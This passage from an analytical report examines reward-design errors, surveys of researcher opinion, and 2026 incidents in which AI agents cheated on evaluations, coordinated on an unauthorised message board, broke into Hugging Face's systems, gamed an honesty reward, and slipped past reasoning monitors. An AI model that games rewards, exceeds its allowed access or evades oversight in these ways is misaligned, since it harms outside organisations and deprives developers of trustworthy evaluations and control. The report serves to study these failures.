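Similarly, AI Impacts found in both 2022 and 2023 that researchers who had thought more about advanced AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

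Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But scepticism could just as easily cause the unfamiliarity, since researchers who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject than those who find it silly. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Knowledge of the literature seems to explain little of the difference between fields. Reinforcement learning researchers were more likely to have heard of alignment, but in Gates's interviews, having heard of it correlated with accepting the argument at less than about 0.17. By the same calculation as for vision, having heard of alignment would account for at most about 6 of the 15 points by which reinforcement learning researchers differed from everyone else. However, this is a crude measure of knowledge, and a better one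 might explain more of the difference.

### Writing rewards by hand

The most appealing explanation is that reinforcement learning researchers accept the argument because they have seen it happen on a small scale. Someone who has watched a simulated boat go in circles to collect points is easily persuaded that a reward can be wrong. Vision researchers usually train classifiers to match human-supplied labels, and a classifier's errors look like ordinary mistakes rather than ways of exploiting the objective.

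This is still conjecture, because neither Gates nor any other survey described here recorded how many reward functions each participant had written or how often one had gone wrong. The table offers some indirect support, since reinforcement learning researchers stood out on the argument about objectives and not on the one about shutdown. But the inference group had the lowest rejection rate, and there is no particular reason to think its members wrote many reward functions. The rejection rate in robotics, where reward design is also common, was only slightly below average.

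Experience could equally make people less worried, if they have usually fixed their bad rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers would then know more about specification errors than anyone else but not necessarily find them more dangerous.

The interviews also date from early 2022, when fewer language researchers worked with rewards. Since then, training language models on human ratings has become routine. If working with rewards makes the argument convincing, language researchers should now accept it more often, while vision researchers who still train ordinary classifiers should have changed less. Repeating the interviews could test this, although publicity about AI risk since 2022 would have affected both groups.

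### Careers and choice of field

Career incentives might also keep some fields sceptical. A researcher whose promotion depends on improving image recognition gains nothing by deciding that another problem is more important, and a company employee may have a financial reason to think the product is safe. The only evidence on this is indirect. People in industry are not consistently less worried than academics, as we would expect them to be if money were a strong influence.

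Incentives seem more likely to affect what researchers do than what they believe. Among the 50 interviewees who answered both questions, 32 per cent of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested in alignment research or already doing it, and 31 per cent of those who never accepted it were interested. Gates came to think that people had answered according to whether they were free to take on a project and whether it was close enough to their existing work. Both may well vary by field, but the groups were far too small to tell. For example, only six language processing researchers answered the question about working on alignment.

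Finally, researchers may choose a field because of their beliefs, rather than form those beliefs by working in it. A student who worries about AI might choose to study robustness or interpretability, and one who is excited by AGI might choose reinforcement learning because it is about agents that act. Nobody has tested this, because it would mean asking students for their views before they specialise and again some years later. The three interviewees who already worked on alignment all accepted both arguments and expected AGI within 50 years, but the interviews cannot show whether they held those views before they started that work.

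## Do developers notice errors in the objectives they write, and what helps them?

Developers tend to catch an error in a reward function when it visibly ruins the system's behavior, and to miss it when it matters only in situations they haven't tried. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning write rewards for a very simple task. Sixteen submitted a reward that failed in at least some versions of the task. The study is better evidence of what developers do than an opinion survey, because the researchers could check every reward against a known right answer.

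### A hungry agent

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 PhD students, 5 research master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. The study calls them all experts, which may overstate the expertise of those who qualified by passing a class.

In their task, a simulated agent spends 200 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after each drink it has a 10 per cent chance per step of becoming thirsty again. It gets hungry as soon as it stops eating. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They had about an hour and received $40, and the ten best could win another $10.

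One correct reward function gave the agent 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. This matched the stated aim, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added extra rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

Booth and colleagues worked out the best behaviour under each submitted reward and measured how well it achieved the real aim. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed this test when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. This suggests that careful designers do not always choose good objectives.

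One participant's reward shows how a sensible-looking choice can fail.

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best state earns the most and the worst state earns the least. But an agent that stands by the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.5 a step without ever eating. Suppose that it instead walks to the food, eats for ten steps and walks back thirsty. Its average reward per step depends on the distance:

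food 3 steps away: (3 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 3 × 0.05) / 16 ≈ 0.71

food 9 steps away: (9 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 0.05) / 28 ≈ 0.50

The longer trip earns barely as much as standing still, and most attempts fail because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. When the food is far away, the agent therefore earns most by staying at the water, hungry, until its time runs out.

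Most participants (83 per cent) chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so how long the agent can stay in each state also matters, but only 30 per cent of participants mentioned this. The participant who wrote the reward above was one of them, and said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would collect points at the water instead of looking for food. The same participant still gave that state a reward of 0.5, which shows that someone can describe a type of error accurately and still make it.

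About half of the participants pointed out a fault in their own reward at least once before changing it. The software gave them good tools for finding faults, with a plot of the agent's success at the real task beside its reward, a map of where the agent spent its time, and a way to watch it. But each training run used only one placement of food and water, and participants tried about four rewards on average. A participant could therefore easily watch an agent succeed and submit a reward that would fail in another placement.

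### How trial and error hides mistakes

Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from companies and universities who had designed a reward in the previous year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, training an agent, looking at what it did, adjusting the reward and training again. Seven said they had seen their agent exploit a loophole and had changed the reward to close it, a count that leaves out any loopholes the practitioners missed.

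Trial and error can also fit a reward too closely to one algorithm, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier placements, 15 had discarded a reward that did better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold for "better" was only four extra steps without hunger in a 200-step run, so some of the 15 may have lost very little, but others lost nearly everything. One participant discarded a reward that gave about 28 hunger-free steps per run with a particular algorithm and submitted one that gave almost none with it.

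A computer experiment in the same paper is more convincing because it doesn't depend on so few people. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, then trained them again with either a different learning rate or a different weight on future rewards. They ranked the rewards each time by how well the agents did. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. A developer who adjusts a reward until an agent performs well may therefore learn more about the algorithm than about the reward.

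Specification errors are harder to notice when an agent is weak or briefly trained, because if it never discovers a loophole, its developer has no reason to look for one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suspect that developers usually train for longer once they have settled on a reward. If so, developers would test the reward most strongly after they had stopped revising it.

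### Eight checks on self-driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them closely, usually with help from their authors. They developed eight checks for rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | Question for the developer | Result |
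|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of its results? | Clearly yes in 13 of 19 publications, with no sign of safeguards in the 8 of these studied closely |
| Order of preference | Can a clearly worse drive earn more than a better one? | Yes in 7 of the 9 rewards that allowed the calculation |
| Risk tolerance | How often could a car crash and still earn more than a parked car? | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
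| Loopholes | Does the trained system earn points by behaving badly? | No blatant cases, but one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | What does the reward leave out? | Not counted |
| Double counting | Does the reward count one outcome twice? | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Did the developer tune the reward to improve the agent's results? | Yes for all 8 publications whose authors described their process |
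| Incomplete description | Does the publication fully describe the problem? | No in 9 of 10 |

The second check is easy to do by hand. One of the rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator that many researchers use:

reward = metres of progress + 0.05 × gain in speed − 0.00002 × damage − 2 × overlap with the pavement − 2 × overlap with the other lane

Speed is in kilometres per hour, and damage and overlap run from 0 to 1. Knox and colleagues compared a safe one-kilometre trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked. They assumed the moving car reaches 60 kilometres per hour, and that the crash happens in the other lane and destroys the car.

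| Drive | Points | Total | Order by reward | A person's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1,000 + 3 | 1,003 | 1 | 1 |
| Crash halfway | 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 | 501 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

A person would rather leave the car parked than drive it when it is certain to crash, but the objective gives the crash 501 more points. It subtracts almost nothing for the damage and only 2 points for being in the wrong lane. Anyone could discover this in a few minutes without training an agent.

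An extra penalty of more than 501 points for a crash would correct the order, but the reward would still be dangerous. With a penalty of 600, each crash would total −99, so a car that crashed ten times for every trip it completed safely would still earn more than a parked one.

The check on risk tolerance finds this kind of error. It calculates how many safe trips there must be for each crash before driving earns as much reward as staying parked. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving earns as much as parking even with about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 crashes roughly once every 2,000 kilometres. For parking to earn more than driving for anyone who crashes more often than that, the crash penalty in the CARLA reward would have to be about 2 million points (2,000 × 1,003 + 501).

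With such a large penalty, an agent that is still learning to drive might find that it does best by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that already drives fairly well, or gradually raising the penalty to its proper value during training.

These reward functions came from research papers, so the results don't show that any company used them in its cars. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. In six of the other eight, crashing still received a higher reward than staying parked.

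The absence of blatant loopholes suggests that trial and error does help. Knox and colleagues think that developers would have noticed a car driving in circles for points and corrected the reward. A reward that penalizes crashes too lightly may not cause such obvious behavior, especially since an agent that crashes also loses the points it could have earned on the rest of its trip.

The review tested the checks on rewards, not on developers. It shows that the people who invented the checks can use them to find errors, but not whether a busy engineer would use them or correct the errors they revealed. There is also little sign that practice in the field changed quickly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still said that self-driving research paid too little attention to reward design.

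### Scoring a reward against human rankings

A developer can extend the second check to many pairs of examples. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned it into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. First, someone who knows the task compares recorded behaviours and says which ones are better. Software then adds up the reward for each behaviour and ranks the same pairs by their totals. Finally, it counts the pairs on which the person and the reward agree (A) and those on which they disagree (D). If there are no ties,

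score = (A − D) / (A + D)

so 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. A tie on only one side moves the score closer to zero. The three CARLA drives make three pairs, with one disagreement between parking and crashing, so that reward scores (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

A fairly high score can hide a serious error, because the score counts every disagreement equally, however bad the mistake. In an example from the paper, a safe drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car with a 90 per cent chance of arriving safely and a 10 per cent chance of crashing earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points on average, more than the parked car. A person would probably prefer to leave the car parked. The person's ranking and the ranking by points agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67, even though the one disagreement is about whether to accept a 10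 per cent chance of a crash.

In a user study, 11 practitioners repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for the hungry agent. They picked the better one 65 per cent of the time without help, 93 per cent with the score, and 95 per cent with the score and a chart of the rankings. Guessing would give 50 per cent. However, the rankings behind the score came from the task's own measure of success, which stood in for a human expert, so participants were getting advice based on the right answer. A real expert might make mistakes, and the study didn't count the time they would need to rank the examples.

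Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, ran a more realistic test. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had chosen the better landing in each of a set of paired video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see the total reward for each clip, and six participants also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on the final rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other five.

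The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The second group's average had a standard error of 20 percentage points, as we would expect if one person's reward worked every time and the other four people's rewards never did. A single extra success would therefore have changed the result considerably.

Participants without the score could have counted the agreements themselves, since they had the totals and knew which clips the expert preferred. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, compared with 44 for those who had the score. If the benefit is real, it probably comes from sparing people a tedious calculation they would otherwise do badly or skip.

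Participants in both studies also found the work easier with the score, but that isn't evidence that they made fewer mistakes. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked people without AI expertise to specify simple tasks, either by describing a desired end state or by assigning rewards. Participants strongly preferred describing end states, but they were about equally accurate with both methods.

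### When watching the system is not enough

In the practitioner survey, 18 of the 24 respondents had evaluated a reward by watching the trained agent, the most common method. This works badly when watching the agent doesn't reveal the important facts.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which a language model writes several rewards, software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one. In one round, eight rewards for a button-pressing robot produced success rates from 0 to 89 per cent. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained robots and judged whether they had done their tasks. For simple work with a robot arm, their ratings closely matched the benchmark's score (a correlation of 0.78). For robots helping simulated patients, the match was much weaker (0.36). Videos don't show how hard a robot presses. One robot earned a good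 score for scratching an itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The same study found faults in a benchmark's own rewards for humanoid robots that walk or crawl. Nine trained agents earned more than three-quarters of the available reward, but the raters considered all nine unnatural. To find out whether the reward was at fault or the agents had just learned something odd, the team wrote some strange behaviours by hand. Hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place scored about as well. Only two people did the rating, and an ugly walk may be acceptable if the robot just has to get somewhere. Still, other developers could run the same test with little effort by scripting a behaviour they definitely don't want and checking how much reward it earns.

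Software can also search for situations that a developer wouldn't think of testing. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a tool that looks for test environments in which the current reward would cause bad behaviour, so that the designer can correct the reward. In one useful environment, the self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A simple rule for choosing difficult tests would have skipped this environment as too easy. The tool should suit errors like those in the hungry-agent study, where many rewards failed only in the harder placements. The experiment used simulated designers, though, so the reported gains may not carry over to people, who can misread a failure or repair it badly.

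Another option is to design the system to allow for errors in its reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the system takes into account other goals that would also explain the reward and avoids risky actions. Booth and colleagues say their results support this approach, since most participants wrote rewards that worked in some placements, and many of those rewards failed in others. The approach may limit the damage from an error, but it doesn't help the developer notice the error.

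### Questions and documents

Before training, a developer can ask what behaviour an objective might encourage. Rani and colleagues call an objective underspecified if some other behaviour would satisfy it as well as the intended one, which suggests looking for such behaviours. Knox and colleagues list outcomes that a driving reward might omit, such as passengers' comfort, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. If a system has already behaved badly, they recommend estimating the reward for what it did and comparing it with the reward for the same behaviour without the bad part. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

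*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes that developers record their choices in a document called a Reward Report. It treats reward hacking as a reminder to specify how a system should reach the desired outcome. Knox and colleagues seem to say the opposite, that developers should reward outcomes and not ways of achieving them. The two positions can be reconciled by separating outcomes from guesses about how to achieve them. Leaving a patient unhurt is an outcome, so it belongs in the reward. Staying in lane is only a guess about how to drive well, and a bad one when a pedestrian steps into the road. Requiring developers to write down which items are outcomes and which are guesses could expose some errors.

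It is less clear whether documentation helps developers notice errors in practice. Knox and colleagues conjecture that writing out the whole problem helps people find mistakes. The two studies by Muslimani and colleagues tested a score, so they don't show that documentation would help.

### How much do small tasks tell us about larger systems?

The hungry-agent study may overstate how often professionals submit bad objectives. Its participants had an hour, a small bonus and no colleagues to check their work, whereas a company can spend months testing a reward function and ask several people to review it.

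But the task was also far easier than most real ones. It involved four numbers, the instructions stated the true aim, and a graph showed how well the agent achieved it. A company developing a self-driving car has no such graph, because people disagree about how to balance speed, comfort and safety. Published driving rewards suggest that extra time isn't enough. Researchers wrote them without a one-hour limit and published them in respected venues, yet most of the rewards ranked a crash above staying parked.

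The 53 per cent failure rate is weak evidence about language models. Many of the participants' errors came from ignoring how rewards add up over time, a mistake that doesn't arise when a grader gives one mark to one reply. It could matter again when a model is rewarded at each step of a long task. For example, a coding agent that gets a point for every passing test may score higher by writing a hundred trivial tests than by fixing one difficult fault.

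Checking the order of preference should transfer more easily. A developer can check whether a reward model or a written rubric scores a clearly worse reply below a better one. If a flattering reply beats an honest one, something is wrong with the objective. But the developer has to think of including a flattering reply, and OpenAI had no test for flattery before it released the faulty GPT-4o update. Muslimani and colleagues face the same difficulty with their score and recommend choosing examples that differ as much as possible. They produced theirs by partly training agents on different rewards, which generates some behaviours nobody would have thought to write down.

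## How have researchers and laboratories responded to failures in real systems?

Some of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022 wanted examples from current systems before they would work on alignment. Such examples now exist. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently in large part to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have since described changes to how they grade models in training and many changes to security, and both have paused some of their work. It is still unclear how researchers elsewhere have reacted, because no large survey seems to have been done since July.

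### Cheating on tests

The earlier examples were milder. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company noticed only late in training that its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack its rewards. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogued similar cheating in its own tests. It concluded that the models cheated despite knowing that users did not want them to, so misunderstood instructions would not explain the behaviour.

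By June 2026, cheating was common enough to spoil METR's (2026) measurement of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

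| How METR treated runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the test can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester leaves those runs out (three of six), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50 per cent, so this choice could put it below, at or above the length of these tasks.

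METR considers none of its three figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its competitors. A tester who looked only at passes would have reported a horizon about 24 times as long as the one METR's usual rule gives. The evaluation does not show which training rewards, if any, taught the model to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of the tasks can also affect how often models cheat.

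METR found the misbehaviour partly reassuring. The model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI reported other incidents to METR, which suggests that the company could also detect worse behaviour. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. This makes it hard to tell from a fall in known failures whether developers have fixed the models' objectives. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post, but METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

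### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long sequences of actions by themselves. Each agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of secret text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

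The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some tasks with no proper solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to produce the secret text without doing the tasks. They could have passed by submitting it, but some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents spent days on ways to fool the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly because they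 hoped to find clues there about the scorer.

METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", more than by stealing answers. OpenAI says a primary driver was agents looking up solutions online, but it also describes agents that continued the attack days after finding the right answer because of what they expected the scorer to check. METR's account has better support. Investigators analysed the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and found that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, although a model's written reasons may not be its real ones.

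Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part. Some refused, and a few wrote that the attack was clearly unethical. Others recognised that it was outside their task but joined in anyway.

The investigation had serious limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and the records were so long and numerous that AI systems had to do much of the reading. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training from the investigation, so the evidence on that comes from OpenAI alone.

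### What part did objectives play?

OpenAI describes an agent whose training task was to recreate a software package. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. This is a specification error, and OpenAI compares it with the boat race and reprints the animation. OpenAI found that this kind of complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Training then reinforced the behaviour, which OpenAI says may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the test.

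The attack on Hugging Face is a less clear case, because it earned the agents no extra marks. They had wrongly inferred from a paper that a scorer existed, and were trying to satisfy it. The most plausible explanation is that faulty rewards in training had taught the model a habit that persisted in a test where it was not rewarded.

Anthropic has better evidence that faulty rewards can have this effect, because it ran an experiment with a comparison. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own training environments (sets of tasks with their rewards) that models had hacked in real training or could have hacked. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader rewarded that. In the cybersecurity simulations, the model behaved worse than it had before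 this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

Anthropic conducted the experiment itself, and ordinary training would not consist entirely of faulty environments. But when Anthropic reviewed its training environments in April 2026, it flagged more than 10 per cent for problems including reward hacking, impossible tasks and bad configuration.

It is less clear that misspecified objectives caused Anthropic's own incidents. In four cases between January and July 2026, its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems while attempting hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that there was no internet access, but someone had left it open by mistake. In a later assessment, Anthropic faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to complete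 a narrow task.

| Possible cause | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards that encouraged cheating in training | OpenAI found them and thinks they may have contributed | Anthropic suspects they contributed but found no single root cause |
| Badly built tests | Many tasks were impossible | The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits |
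| Poor containment | Agents escaped through previously unknown security flaws | Internet access was open, so the models had nothing to escape from |
| Poor monitoring | The company's monitors of written reasoning were not running on these tests | Staff generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and only afterwards |

Anthropic also looked for biased reasoning in its training records. It found examples, but they did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging biased reasoning. This is a good reason not to attribute every failure of 2026 to a misspecified objective.

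### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic had responded to faulty objectives before any of these incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The company had given the model a reward meant to encourage honesty, and the model was raising its score by adding more and more caveats. It was also writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the training environments.

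In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were creating them faster than its systems could check them. It rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. The freeze also gave it time to fix configuration errors that had caused it to accidentally train on models' written reasoning. Anthropic fears that such training can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

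This is fairly direct evidence that developers recognised specification errors and acted on them. The same document shows that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use longer than necessary.

OpenAI's main change to its objectives is to use more graders that assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The attack showed that agents rarely gave up, and these rewards should help with that. But the graders are also proxies, and if they rewarded stopping too generously, a model could score well by declaring difficult tasks impossible. OpenAI's account does not include results showing how well it has balanced persistence against stopping.

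| | Objectives and grading | Security and monitoring | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Graders that consider how a model did the task; training to stay within the task and distrust unauthorised instructions | Stronger isolation of tests; monitoring of written reasoning in more training and testing | Paused some training; still had its largest planned run on hold on 26 August |
| Anthropic | Removal or repair of faulty environments; training to reduce reckless behaviour | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; rules for outside testers | Paused cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training |
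| "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter | No specific request in its central appeal | No specific request in its central appeal | Asks the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary |

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge has a solution before using it, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false ("you do not have internet access"). Both measures improve the test without changing the rewards used in training.

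Much of the security work would be sensible even if every objective were correct, since people can also steal or misuse a capable model. This work can limit the damage from a faulty objective, but the model will still have learned the wrong thing. OpenAI's responders must now pause a run after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule addresses an obvious weakness, since OpenAI staff had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what that activity meant.

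The pauses had more than one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* mentions the Hugging Face attack and, separately, early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI had also paused internal access to another model before it linked its agents to the attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model, which could work on one task for a long time, had failed in ways the company's tests had not anticipated. OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures and then restored limited access.

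Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, linked the larger pause to evidence about how models behave. "I expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI development," he wrote in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi. A company can make such a statement with little effort, and laboratories have reasons to look responsible after a public failure. The pauses are better evidence of concern, because OpenAI says they caused significant costs and delays.

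In September OpenAI published a document about safety cases for training advanced AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. The idea comes from safety-critical industries. Applying it to training makes sense because the OpenAI model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. A convincing case would have to cover the model's objectives as well as its containment, since a model that has learned to cheat will look for ways around it.

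### Were these ordinary engineering faults?

A less alarming interpretation is that the agents were only doing their tasks and engineers had left security gaps. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also said that its models had not acted with malicious intent.

The strongest support for this reading is that ordinary precautions seem to help a lot. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

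However, Russell's argument does not depend on malice, so the absence of malice does not count against it. An agent that breaks into a real company to get a better score is close to what he described.

On 30 July, Anthropic also gave a less alarming explanation of its incidents, saying they were closer to operational failures because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further work, it abandoned that explanation because it decided it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Researchers restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record of its incident and added hints that its surroundings were real. The model mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with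 about 30 per cent for two newer models. This suggests that developers can reduce the problem, though they have not eliminated it.

Fixing such faults also depends on someone noticing them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their tests. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI started the investigation that connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found an incident from January that its first search had missed.

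Better monitoring may not catch everything either. When Anthropic ran its new monitors of written reasoning on the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI attack, took a much darker view. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called it a major warning shot and said it might be the last one people get. A single incident is far from enough to establish that. But the attack can be both an engineering fault and a safety risk, as a bridge collapse can. Each mistake at OpenAI was fairly ordinary, and the agents were capable enough to combine them.

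METR now wants companies to record these failures systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know which motives lay behind the behaviour and how those motives arose in training. Its brief at OpenAI did not include how they arose. Its new agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and gives it access to records from outside the period of the incidents, so it may learn more about causes there.

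### The employees' letter and opinion in the wider field

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Willison (2026) reported a total of 1,324 by early August.

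The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary. The letter mainly addresses the possibility that AI will soon automate AI research. Someone could sign it out of fear of misspecified objectives, but also out of fear of hackers, foreign governments or the speed of change.

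More than a thousand employees signed the letter, which shows that concern about pace is not confined to a few people inside these companies. Nobody knows how many employees read the letter and declined to sign, so the signatures don't show what percentage share the concern. The signatories all worked for companies building advanced models, whereas most respondents to the surveys of AI researchers were academics. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so signing probably carried little risk for their staff and may even have helped their careers.

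Company statements are also a poor guide to the field. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's risk report of 14 August raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is one laboratory's assessment of its own systems. Anthropic's incidents are unlikely to explain the change, because the report covers the period to 15 July, before the company began searching for them.

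The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 came after the attack, but it apparently had no earlier round for comparison, so it cannot show whether opinion changed. AI Impacts' most recent published survey dates from December 2024. No one seems to have asked the researchers who requested examples in 2022 whether these were the kind they had in mind.

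## What changes researchers' minds?

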